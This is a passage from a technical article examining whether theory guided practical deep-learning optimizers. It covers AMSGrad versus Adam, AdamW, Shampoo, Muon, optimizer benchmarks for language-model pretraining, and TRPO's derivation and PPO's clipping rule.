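The guarantee also covers only convex problems. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex problem on which AMSGrad can converge to a local maximum. If the learning rate doesn't shrink toward zero, the results in *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) apply to AMSGrad as well as Adam.

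In experiments that Reddi and colleagues called preliminary, AMSGrad did as well as Adam or better on small image classifiers. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) independently compared 15 optimizers on eight problems, with four tuning budgets and four learning-rate schedules, for a total of 53,760 runs. With the largest tuning budget and a constant learning rate, Adam had the better average test result on five problems and AMSGrad on three. Adam's clearest win was on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where it reached 54.8% accuracy against AMSGrad's 52.3%. AMSGrad's clearest win was on photographs of house numbers, where it reached 95.6% against Adam's 94.8%.

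The result depends on the budget and the learning-rate schedule. With the same budget and a schedule that raises and then lowers the learning rate, Adam and AMSGrad each won four problems. With a medium budget and a smoothly falling learning rate, Adam won six. AMSGrad did badly at its default settings, but its default learning rate was ten times Adam's, so the poor results may come from that default rather than the method.

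If Adam's flaw had hurt its performance on these problems, AMSGrad should have beaten it fairly consistently. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig also counted 59 runs that diverged after tuning. SGD and AdaGrad, which both have the convex guarantee that Adam lacks, accounted for 45 of them, though the researchers warn that these numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. The comparison also left out transformers, the networks behind language models, so it can't rule out a benefit there.

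AMSGrad never came close to replacing Adam. The same study counted mentions of each optimizer in the titles and abstracts of preprints, and found 119 for Adam and 11 for AMSGrad in 2020. Heilman and Mohanty say that Adam still appears to be more widely used, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees. Theorists did use AMSGrad. According to *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Adam-type Reinforcement Learning Algorithms under Markovian Sampling* (2020), researchers widely used it to understand why adaptive methods succeed, so they often explained Adam's success with proofs about AMSGrad.

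### The correction that people adopted

AdamW fixes a more ordinary problem with how Adam applies weight decay. To keep parameters from growing too large, practitioners often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which adds λw to the gradient. Under plain SGD this is equivalent to weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step, so many programs treated the two as the same. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that they differ under Adam, because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient.

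Take two parameters that both equal 1, with √v̂ at 0.1 for one and 10 for the other, and let λ be 0.1. With the penalty in the loss, Adam pulls them toward zero by roughly α and 0.01α, a hundredfold difference that nobody intended. AdamW takes the shrinkage out of the division:

w_{t+1} = w_t − α m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε) − αλw_t.

Both parameters now shrink by 0.1α. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models.

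Loshchilov and Hutter reported that AdamW generalized substantially better than Adam and could compete with SGD with momentum on image classification, where Adam had usually done worse. AdamW was also easier to tune, because the best amount of weight decay no longer depended on the learning rate. Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained with it. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls AdamW the de facto standard of the last decade and credits its robustness and ease of tuning. Newer optimizers now beat it, but *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in its tests their advantage shrinks as models grow.

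AdamW did not fix the convergence failure, and Heilman and Mohanty's counterexample applies to it too. It also had some basis in theory, since it began with a short piece of algebra showing that two supposedly equivalent procedures differ. The important difference between AdamW and AMSGrad is probably how often the defect each one addresses matters. In every run that used a penalty, Adam distorted it at every step, whereas the convergence failure needs gradients in a particular pattern.

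### How both theorems can be true

Adam's defenders later found a theoretical reply. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, noticed that Reddi and colleagues choose the settings first and then construct a problem to defeat them. Practitioners have a problem first and then choose the settings. The two claims are:

- For every β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails.
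- For every problem in a broad class, there are values of β₁ and β₂ with which Adam converges.

The two results are compatible, because each problem can have settings that make Adam converge even if no single choice of settings works for every problem. The same is true of gradient descent, since the learning rates that work depend on the curvature of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues proved the second claim for a fixed number of batches and fixed bounds on the curvature and on the noise in the gradients. If β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem, and β₁ < √β₂, Adam approaches the region where the gradient is close to zero. A large β₂ makes v change slowly, so one unusual batch has little effect on the step size. They also proved that Adam can diverge to infinity on some problems in the same class when β₂ is too small, so whether Adam converges can depend on how it is tuned.

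They checked the pattern by training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of small images, with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂. With a large β₂, the error was low for almost every β₁. In one region where both were small, the error was about 1.4 times as high, which is far from catastrophic.

The new theorem's guarantee is nearly as far removed from real training runs as the counterexample is. An extended version by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, proves convergence on shuffled data when 1 − β₂ is no larger than about 1/n^5.5, where n is the number of batches. With 1,000 batches, β₂ would have to be within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1, which is closer than standard double-precision numbers can represent and far closer than the default of 0.999. Zhang and colleagues call the condition sufficient and don't claim that it is tight, so Adam may well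 converge at much lower values of β₂, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does. The theorem also assumes bounded curvature, which neural networks lack.

The result has proved more useful for showing which way to adjust β₂ as batch size changes than for setting its exact value. The threshold rises with n, so smaller batches should need a larger β₂. Zhang and colleagues collected several later studies of language models that fit this prediction. In one, the best β₂ for a 1.2-billion-parameter model was 0.999 with batches of 64 and 0.95 with batches of 2,048 or more.

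### What the counterexample can predict

A worst-case theorem shows that a failure is possible and can identify the conditions that cause it, but it doesn't show how common those conditions are. Reddi and colleagues had a practical reason to look for a failure, since others had seen Adam-like methods fail on tasks with very many possible outputs, where large, informative gradients are rare and fade from Adam's running average too quickly. AMSGrad or a larger β₂ is worth trying on such tasks. Benchmarks may also understate the problem if, as Recht pointed out, the networks in use already suit Adam.

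AMSGrad's repair may have a drawback for people who never run into Adam's convergence failure. It uses the largest v so far to limit each parameter's steps, so a burst of unusually large gradients early in training can keep those steps small for the rest of the run. People had moved from AdaGrad to running averages because AdaGrad's early gradients had a similar lasting effect, and AMSGrad brings some of that back to secure the proof.

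## Do Shampoo and Muon show theory beating Adam?

Shampoo and Muon are optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. Unlike AMSGrad, they have beaten well-tuned variants of Adam in independent comparisons, and the mathematics behind each came before the method's first successes. They are therefore the best evidence in optimization that theory can help people find better methods. But their advantage is much smaller than first reported, and recent experiments have undermined the standard explanation of why Muon works.

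### How Shampoo follows from a regret bound

AdaGrad has a full version as well as the rule that led to Adam. The full version sums the matrix ggᵀ over every gradient g so far and multiplies each new gradient by the inverse square root of that sum. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the summed matrix has 10¹² entries.

Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, replaced it with two much smaller matrices. If G is the layer's gradient, written as a matrix of the same shape as the weights W, the method accumulates

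L_t = L_{t−1} + G_tG_tᵀ

R_t = R_{t−1} + G_tᵀG_t

and updates the weights by

W_{t+1} = W_t − αL_t^{−1/4} G_t R_t^{−1/4}.

For the layer above, L and R together have two million entries. Shampoo needs only the gradients, whereas K-FAC also needs outputs sampled from the model.

The fourth roots come from the proof. L and R both grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps T, so the two inverse fourth roots together shrink like 1/√T, the usual rate in this kind of analysis. For convex losses, Gupta and colleagues proved that

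regret ≤ √(2r) · D · Tr(L_T^{1/4}) · Tr(R_T^{1/4}),

where r is the highest rank of any gradient matrix, D is the largest distance between the weights and the point of comparison, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Under mild conditions each trace grows like T^{1/4}, so regret grows like √T, which is the best possible rate. The main step of the proof shows that Shampoo's combined matrix is at least as large as full AdaGrad's, apart from the factor r. An overestimate makes the steps shorter, which is safe in a proof but turned out to be a nuisance in real networks.

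### Why Shampoo needed Adam's step lengths

The version of Shampoo used on large networks departs from the theorem in two ways. Matrix roots take a lot of computation, so implementations recompute them only occasionally, often every 100 steps, and reuse the old ones in between. They also use a technique called grafting, which keeps only the direction of Shampoo's update for each layer and takes its length from another optimizer, usually Adam.

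Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues (2025) found in *Purifying Shampoo* that grafting was essential. They trained image classifiers on Imagewoof, a set of dog photographs, and recomputed the roots every 100 steps. Without grafting, Shampoo did worse than AdamW at every setting they tried, and many runs diverged.

They traced the problem partly to the overestimate. If the entries of an m × n gradient matrix are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, Shampoo's update is shorter than Adam's by a factor of (mn)^{1/4}, which is 10 for a 100 × 100 layer and about 32 for a 1,000 × 1,000 layer. A single learning rate cannot correct both layers. Stale roots add a second error because the update's length then depends on the matrices' old eigenvalues, which may no longer suit the current gradients. Grafting hides both errors by discarding the length of Shampoo's update.

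Eschenhagen and colleagues tested this explanation's predictions. Recomputing the roots at every step should make grafting unnecessary only where layers have similar scales, and it did so for a vision transformer but not for ConvNeXt V2, whose layers are more varied. Correcting the scale as well should help further. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (Morwani, Shapira and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that the square of Shampoo's approximation is much closer to the best approximation with this two-matrix structure. Squaring it turns the inverse fourth roots into inverse square roots. When Eschenhagen and colleagues used inverse square roots, corrected for overall size and recomputed the roots at every step, Shampoo matched or beat the grafted version on both networks. The regret bound had therefore led to a useful structure, but the exponent it gave was not the best choice.

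SOAP, which Vyas and colleagues introduced for language models, corrects the scale without grafting. It rotates each gradient into the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of L and R, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back. The rotation can be stale, but Adam's running average of squared gradients changes at every step, which keeps the update's length sensible. In the Imagewoof tests, this kind of correction gave a lower training loss than grafting, and Adam's best learning rate carried over to it. SOAP combines a derived method with a largely ad hoc one, and at very large batch sizes it is still far from the limit set by full Gauss-Newton.

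### What Muon does to a matrix

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024. It accumulates gradients, as ordinary momentum does, and then changes the accumulated matrix before using it:

B_t = μB_{t−1} + G_t

B_t = UΣVᵀ

W_{t+1} = W_t − αUVᵀ.

The middle line is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection (Vᵀ), a stretch along perpendicular axes (Σ) and another rotation or reflection (U). The amounts of stretch are the singular values. Muon orthogonalizes the matrix, meaning it sets all the singular values to 1.

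The matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), for example, stretches the direction (1, 1) by 9 and the direction (1, −1) by 1, so an ordinary step would mostly change how the layer responds to the first direction. Setting both singular values to 1 gives the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which treats the two directions equally. Muon's developers had noticed that a few directions dominate the updates of SGD and Adam in transformers, and they speculated that the weak directions matter for learning.

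An exact decomposition at every step would be too slow, so Muon uses a Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It first divides the matrix by the root of its summed squared entries, about 9.06 here. Each step then turns every singular value s into

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

and leaves the directions alone. For the example, this gives:

| Newton-Schulz steps | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
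|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Muon stops after five steps, when the ratio of the two values has fallen from 9 to about 0.9. Neither value is 1, and more steps would not make them 1. The developers chose these coefficients because they raise small values quickly, after finding that final values anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3 did no harm. Very small values still end well below that range. Each step multiplies them by at most 3.4445, which compounds to about 485 over five steps, so a singular value that starts at 0.0001 ends below 0.05. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) treats this as the main limitation of the iteration.

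Muon is Shampoo without accumulated matrices, with momentum added before the orthogonalization and a faster way to compute it. If Shampoo uses only the current gradient G, L is GGᵀ and R is GᵀG. The inverse fourth roots of L and R each divide every singular value of G by its square root, so together they turn every singular value into 1, as Muon's orthogonalization does.

### Theory first, then a speed record

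The idea of orthogonalizing gradients is older than Muon. According to *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), Carlson and colleagues used it in 2015 to train restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network. In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and two colleagues orthogonalized gradients before applying momentum. In their best experimental setup, the method performed worse than well-tuned SGD with momentum.

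*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, September 2024) showed that Shampoo without accumulation is steepest descent under the spectral norm, a measure of matrix size. Its appendix recommended computing the update with Newton-Schulz iterations. Bernstein and Newhouse sent the paper to Jordan, and on 15 October Muon set a record in NanoGPT speedrunning, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. It beat the previous record, set with AdamW, by 35%. *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, a later paper from the same line of theory, mentions that Muon uses its methods.

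So the theory came before the record, if only by weeks. It began as an after-the-fact explanation of Shampoo, and that explanation suggested a simpler and faster optimizer. The developers worked out the rest of Muon through trials. They found that momentum works better before the orthogonalization than after it, tuned the coefficients, and found that the input and output layers should use AdamW. They had a theoretical reason to treat the input layer differently but knew of none for the output layer.

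A speedrun is a good test in one respect, because contestants have a reason to tune the old method as well as the new one. Each AdamW step is faster than a Muon step, so if AdamW learned as much per token, anyone could have set a record by switching back to it. However, the contest covers only small models and short runs, and its results still depend on how hard people search for improvements. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents try about 10,000 runs on a version that limits changes mostly to the optimizer and its settings. The best agent cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

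### How large is the advantage?

Shampoo's strongest result comes from AlgoPerf, a competition that measures how quickly optimizers reach set targets on eight tasks, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. All entries run on the same hardware and get the same small tuning budget. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) analysed the 18 submissions to the first round. A version of Shampoo won, training about 28% faster than the baseline, a tuned variant of AdamW called NAdamW. This is wall-clock time, so it includes Shampoo's extra computation in each step.

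Shampoo's closest rival was Schedule-Free AdamW, which changes how Adam averages its steps and has no matrix preconditioner. Shampoo was only about 2% faster on average. It was the fastest on just two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the best entry. Kasimbeg and colleagues attribute its win to consistency, a kind of robustness one would want from a principled method. But the winning program recomputed its roots every 100 steps and took its step lengths from Adam, so the result supports Shampoo with its heuristics and provides little evidence about the method in the theorem.

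The largest claims for language models concerned Muon. A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI found that it matched AdamW with about 52% of the training computation, and they used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that this doesn't mean every version of Muon "halves every training bill". The result depends on how well the baseline was tuned, and Wen and colleagues found that poorly tuned baselines were common. Several papers that claimed to double AdamW's speed had used the same baseline recipe, taken from GPT-3. Raising that recipe's learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

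Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rivals one setting at a time, repeating the search until nothing improved. They measured speedup as the number of tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the rival needs. The largest speedups, from Muon, SOAP and a third matrix method called Kron, fell from as much as 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. At that size, the lower loss no longer improved results on other tasks: average accuracy over ten benchmarks was 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. NAdamW, a small change to AdamW's momentum, was about as fast as Muon.

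Sophia is a principled method that failed this test. It approximates part of the Hessian, following Newton's method, and its developers reported a twofold speedup over AdamW. They had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their program didn't fully shuffle the data, which lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With proper shuffling, Wen and colleagues found no significant gain from Sophia on models below 0.5 billion parameters.

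The matrix methods, by contrast, kept an advantage after careful tuning, though their derivations differ. Shampoo's matrices come from a regret bound. Kron, as *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* explains, fits its matrix to an objective minimized by the inverse square root of the average of ggᵀ. Muon accumulates no such matrix. SOAP, Kron and Muon all gave speedups of about 1.3 times on models below 0.52 billion parameters, which suggests treating weights as matrices matters more than which theorem a method starts from.

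### Why do two careful benchmarks disagree?

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ran a similar comparison, training about 2,900 models, and got a different ranking. The best optimizers at their largest standard model size were AdEMAMix and MARS, neither of which uses a matrix preconditioner. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower momentum average to AdamW, and MARS is the variance-reduced method.

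| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes (standard architecture) | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 124 to 720 million |
| Tokens per batch, smallest model | at least 400,000 | 16,000 to 262,000 |
| Learning rates, larger models | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Leading methods | Muon, SOAP, Kron | AdEMAMix, MARS |

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. AdEMAMix and MARS average out gradient noise, so small batches should favour them. This explanation fits AdEMAMix fairly well but not MARS, which did badly with the smallest batches in Semenov and colleagues' own tests and gained a lot from larger ones. Batch size also can't explain the results at 720 million parameters, where Semenov and colleagues used about a million tokens per batch and still ranked the same two methods first.

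For those runs, Wen and colleagues point to tuning instead. Semenov and colleagues carried some settings over from smaller models and used learning rates several times lower than the best ones Wen and colleagues found for a 520-million-parameter model. Wen and colleagues also gave the input layer its own learning rate under Muon, which helped. Tuning seems the more likely cause, since they showed that doubling SOAP's best learning rate erased its lead over MARS. Nobody can be sure without repeating the larger runs with the same search.

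Although the two studies rank the optimizers differently, both found that the lead changes with the length of training. Muon was best in Wen and colleagues' shorter runs, but SOAP and Kron overtook it in runs with at least eight times the standard amount of data. Semenov and colleagues found that the original Muon, which had no weight decay, did much worse than a version with it. Weight decay isn't part of the spectral derivation, so here too an addition from outside the theory had a large effect. They also tested ADOPT, an optimizer designed to fix Adam's convergence failure. It was among the leaders in longer runs with medium batches, a better result than AMSGrad ever had.

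### Muon in large models

Some of the strongest open-weight models were trained with Muon, including Kimi K2 and GLM-5, according to NVIDIA. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, though it uses only a small fraction of them for each token. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa et al., 2026) also cites GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 as large-scale successes for this family of optimizers. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, now includes Muon.

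This is hard to reconcile with the trend Wen and colleagues measured. They fitted curves to 16 runs, extrapolated them to a model with 7 billion parameters, and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at that size. If the trend continued to a trillion parameters, Muon would be a strange choice. But a 7-billion-parameter model is almost six times the size of the largest one they trained, and the predicted difference is so small that modest errors in the curves could reverse it. Large developers also use much bigger batches, and researchers at Essential AI have found that Muon can make good use of larger batches than Adam can.

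Adoption by several competing developers is good evidence that Muon is reliable at this size and not noticeably worse than AdamW. It is weak evidence about the size of the gain, since a developer who trains a trillion-parameter model with Muon has no reason to pay for a second one with AdamW to compare.

### Does the spectral norm explain Muon?

Whether Muon works is a separate matter from whether its theory gives the right reason. The theory starts from the fact that "steepest" depends on how one measures the length of a step, as with the natural gradient. Bernstein and Newhouse choose the update ΔW that minimizes

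⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (λ/2)‖ΔW‖²,

where ⟨G, ΔW⟩ is the change in loss to first order and λ sets the price of a large step. For the norm they use the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, or equivalently the most that the matrix can stretch any input. The solution is

ΔW = −(sum of singular values of G / λ) · UVᵀ.

In the example with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and an inner product with the gradient of 9 + 1 = 10. The gradient scaled down to the same norm has an inner product with the original gradient of 82/9, or about 9.1. Orthogonalizing therefore gives more descent for the same maximum stretch.

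The choice of norm needs its own justification, because the same recipe gives ordinary gradient descent under one norm and sign descent, a simplified Adam, under another. Bernstein and Newhouse point out that a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix, so limiting the spectral norm of an update limits how far it can move any output. For a linear model with squared error and normalized inputs, they prove that the loss after an update is at most

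loss + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + ½(d_in/d_out)‖ΔW‖²,

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Minimizing this bound gives the orthogonalized update. It is a sound argument for a linear model, and they acknowledge that deep networks need heavier machinery and that the role of the running averages remains open.

Muon doesn't follow the derivation exactly either. It leaves out the sum of singular values, so its steps keep the same size when the gradient shrinks. PyTorch offers two rules for scaling the step to a layer's shape. One matches the typical size of AdamW's updates so that users can keep their AdamW settings.

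To test how much the exact geometry matters, Shumaylov and colleagues built an optimizer called Kaon, which keeps the directions U and V but replaces the singular values with random numbers. Where Muon turns 9 and 1 into roughly 1 and 1, Kaon might turn them into 0.4 and 0.9. Kaon isn't steepest descent under any norm of the relevant kind, because steepest descent under such a norm never gives a larger singular value a smaller step. It still matched Muon closely on small GPT-2 models, over three random seeds and a range of learning rates.

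They also proved that a random method of this sort converges, under assumptions much like those used for Muon. So a convergence guarantee for Muon is no evidence for its geometry, because an optimizer that its inventors call "absurd" can have one too.

Kaon alone is weaker evidence against the spectral theory than it looks. If the random values are independent of the ones they replace, they average to a constant over many steps, so the average update is a multiple of UVᵀ, as in Muon. One could describe Kaon as Muon with added noise, and small-batch training already tolerates a lot of noise.

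Their other optimizer, Freon, avoids this objection. It raises each singular value to the power 1 − 2c, so that c = 0 gives gradient descent and c = ½ gives Muon. On GPT-2, values of c around ⅔ did about as well as Muon or slightly better. At ⅔, the singular values 9 and 1 become 0.48 and 1, so the weaker direction gets the larger step every time. Averaging cannot turn this into Muon, and the spectral theory gives no reason to expect it to work. Deleting the largest 5% of singular values helped gradient descent, but it still did worse than Muon. The successful methods all shrink the large singular values relative to the small ones. The theory predicts this correctly, but making all the singular values equal, as it prescribes, seems unnecessary.

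Shumaylov and colleagues offer an explanation based on step size. They write the change in loss from one step as

−Φ(γ − αλ/2)αλ,

where λ is now the curvature along the update, γ measures how well the batch's slope agrees with the slope on all the data, and Φ is the batch's squared slope divided by the curvature. The best learning rate is γ/λ, which lowers the loss by ½Φγ². In a simplified regression problem, gradient descent with the best rate at every step beat Muon's update, but only with rates that swung wildly from one step to the next. Muon's best rate hardly changed. Since people train with smooth schedules, this would give Muon a large practical advantage. The evidence for it is thin outside that problem, however, and Shumaylov and colleagues themselves found that the simplified model describes the layers of GPT-2 badly.

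Other work from 2026 studies the gap between exact orthogonalization and the five-step approximation used in practice. *Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz* (2026) argues that stopping early smooths the update, which can help on losses with sharp corners. If so, the approximation may be better than the exact method, as it was for K-FAC. *From Spectral to Frobenius* shows that the number of steps, the polynomial and a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero can determine which solution Muon approaches in the long run. This may be because, once gradients are much smaller than that constant, all singular values stay tiny and five steps multiply them by nearly the same factor, so Muon behaves like gradient descent. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists several existing interpretations of Muon and proposes another. With so many accounts available, fitting the known results is a weak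 test. A good account would have to predict something new, such as how Kaon and Freon would perform on models with billions of parameters.

Shumaylov and colleagues end by asking whether a theory can be useful in practice if the geometry it describes isn't needed. Muon's history suggests it can, since Bernstein and Newhouse's account of Shampoo helped produce an optimizer that large developers now use. The same theory led to Scion, which assigns a norm to each type of layer and derives rules for keeping the same settings as networks get wider. Anyone can test what those rules predict about width, whether or not the spectral norm is why Muon trains faster.

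## Why did PPO replace TRPO?

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) comes from a theorem about how far a policy can safely change in one update. Its successor, PPO, replaced TRPO's constrained update with a rule that takes a few lines of code. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), PPO became the default for large-scale reinforcement learning. Its success is limited evidence against the principled method, because much of PPO's lead came from changes to its code that would have helped TRPO too, and PPO took the core of its objective from TRPO's theory.

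### Policy gradients and advantages

The policy gradient converts the rewards that follow an agent's actions into an update. Up to a constant factor, the slope of the expected total reward is

E[∇log π(a|s) · A(s, a)],

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s (the situation the agent is in), and the average covers the states and actions that the policy meets when it runs. The first factor points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The second, the advantage, is the expected total reward after that action minus the policy's average from the same state. If a policy chooses equally often between two actions that lead to totals of 10 and 6, the average is 8 and the advantages are +2 and −2, so the update makes the first action more likely. Programs usually estimate the average with a second network, the value network.

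Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the program multiplies a reward t steps ahead by 0.99ᵗ, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size.

The policy gradient gives a direction for each update but not a step size. Too large a step does more damage in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because the policy collects its own training data. If a bad update makes a walking robot fall over, its next batch of data comes from falling rather than walking, whereas an image classifier still trains on the same photographs. In 2002, Sham Kakade proposed the natural policy gradient, which applies the natural gradient to policies and so measures a step by the KL divergence between the old and new policies, but the user still had to choose the step size.

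### The bound behind TRPO

TRPO's derivation starts from an identity that Kakade and John Langford published in the same year. Let η(π) be a policy's expected discounted reward. Then

η(π_new) = η(π_old) + E_new[A_old(s₀, a₀) + γA_old(s₁, a₁) + γ²A_old(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the average follows the new policy but the advantages are those of the old one. To see why, write V(s) for the old policy's expected reward from state s. On average, the advantage at step t is r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is the reward. When these terms add up with their discounts, every V except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. They cancel, which leaves the new policy's total reward minus V(s₀), and V(s₀) averages to η(π_old).

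It follows that a new policy can't be worse if its actions have a non-negative average advantage in every state. With estimated advantages, some states will almost always fail this test, and then it matters how often the new policy visits them. Nobody has data on that yet. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore used the states that the old policy visits. The result is a surrogate objective, L, which has the same value and slope as η at the old policy. A small enough step that raises L must also raise η, and they proved a bound that shows how small it has to be:

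η(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C · max_s KL(π_old ‖ π_new), with C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)².

A_max is the size of the largest advantage, and the KL divergence is measured in the state where the policy changes most. Kakade and Langford had a similar bound, but only for policies that mix the old policy with one other. Extending the bound to any stochastic policy made it relevant to neural networks.

In the proof, both policies use the same random numbers, so in any state they choose different actions with probability at most α, the largest total variation distance between them. The surrogate correctly accounts for their first disagreement. Error arises only after a second one, so it is proportional to α². Since α² is never larger than the KL divergence, the KL divergence can replace it in the bound. The right-hand side of the bound equals η(π_old) at the old policy, so maximizing it at every update can never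 lower the true reward.

The guarantee is valid, but it covers only very small updates. With a discount of 0.99 and a maximum advantage of 1, C is 4 × 0.99/0.01², or 39,600. An update that raises the surrogate by 0.1 is guaranteed to improve the policy only if the KL divergence stays below 0.1/39,600, or about 0.0000025. Within that limit, a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability could raise the probability of one of them from 50% to only about 50.1%.

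TRPO's experiments allowed a KL divergence of 0.01, about 4,000 times as much, which would let the same policy move to 57%. If no state exceeds a KL of 0.01, the total variation is at most 0.07 and the average advantage in any state is at most 0.14. The discounted weights of all the steps add up to 100, so the surrogate can rise by no more than about 14, while the penalty for such a step is 396. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that steps of the size TRPO takes will improve the policy. The sharper form of Pinsker's inequality would halve C, but the penalty would still be far larger than the possible gain.

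### From the theorem to TRPO's program

Schulman and colleagues were open about how much they had to change.

| Change | Reason | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit on KL replaces the penalty C | C allows only tiny steps, and a smaller penalty is hard to choose reliably | The guarantee, since no theorem supports a limit of 0.01 |
| The limit applies to the average KL instead of the largest | A separate limit for every state is impractical | Protection in individual states |
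| Estimates from sampled rewards replace exact advantages | The exact values are unknown | Certainty that raising L helps |
| A straight line replaces the surrogate, and a quadratic replaces KL | The simplified problem has a known solution, the natural policy gradient direction | Accuracy over longer steps |
| Ten conjugate gradient iterations replace the inverse Fisher matrix | The matrix is too large to store | The exact direction |
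| A line search shortens the step until L improves and the KL limit holds | The approximations sometimes produce disastrous steps | Nothing from the theory, but it checks only sampled data, not the true reward |

Averaging the KL divergence across states loses the most protection. If a policy stays the same in 99 states out of 100 and has a KL divergence of 1 in the last, the average is 0.01 and TRPO accepts the step. Schulman and colleagues tested the stricter limit, which applies to each state separately, only on balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy, because it was impractical elsewhere. The policy learned a little more slowly under the stricter limit, which otherwise had a similar effect.

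Conjugate gradient solves the equation Fx = g, where F is the Fisher matrix and g is the gradient, without building F. It needs only the products of F with a series of vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Ten products would make up over 90% of the computation, so Schulman and colleagues computed them on a tenth of the data, which reduced the computation for all ten to about that of one gradient.

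Despite these departures, TRPO did well. It learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, and its scores on Atari video games were reasonable, though often below those of earlier methods. A KL limit of 0.01 worked for all of these tasks, as one would hope, since it limits changes in the policy rather than in its parameters. The natural policy gradient, with a tuned but fixed step size, learned the two easier control tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. Both methods use the same update direction, so this comparison is good evidence for controlling the KL divergence at every update. It provides little support for the bound, which would have made the steps thousands of times smaller.

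### PPO's clipping rule

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted TRPO's reliability without its complicated update. Their starting point was TRPO's surrogate, which a program can estimate from old data by weighting each sampled action by the ratio

r = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s).

If the new policy chooses an action twice as often as the old one did, its advantage counts double. PPO limits how much a program can gain by changing this ratio. It maximizes the average of

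min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. The usual ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 50%.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | PPO's term | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 55% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the probability further |
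| +1 | 65% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 35% | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 65% | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 | Lowers the probability |

In the last row, a bad action has become more likely. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty, so the gradient can correct the mistake. The gradient is zero once a change has gone far enough in the favourable direction, so PPO can take many small steps on the same batch of data with an ordinary optimizer such as Adam, whereas TRPO takes one large step per batch.

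TRPO's theory suggests a penalty on KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues compared this penalty with clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. Clipping's lead depended on the setting, since it scored 0.70 with ε at 0.3. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39. PPO also beat TRPO on almost all of these tasks.

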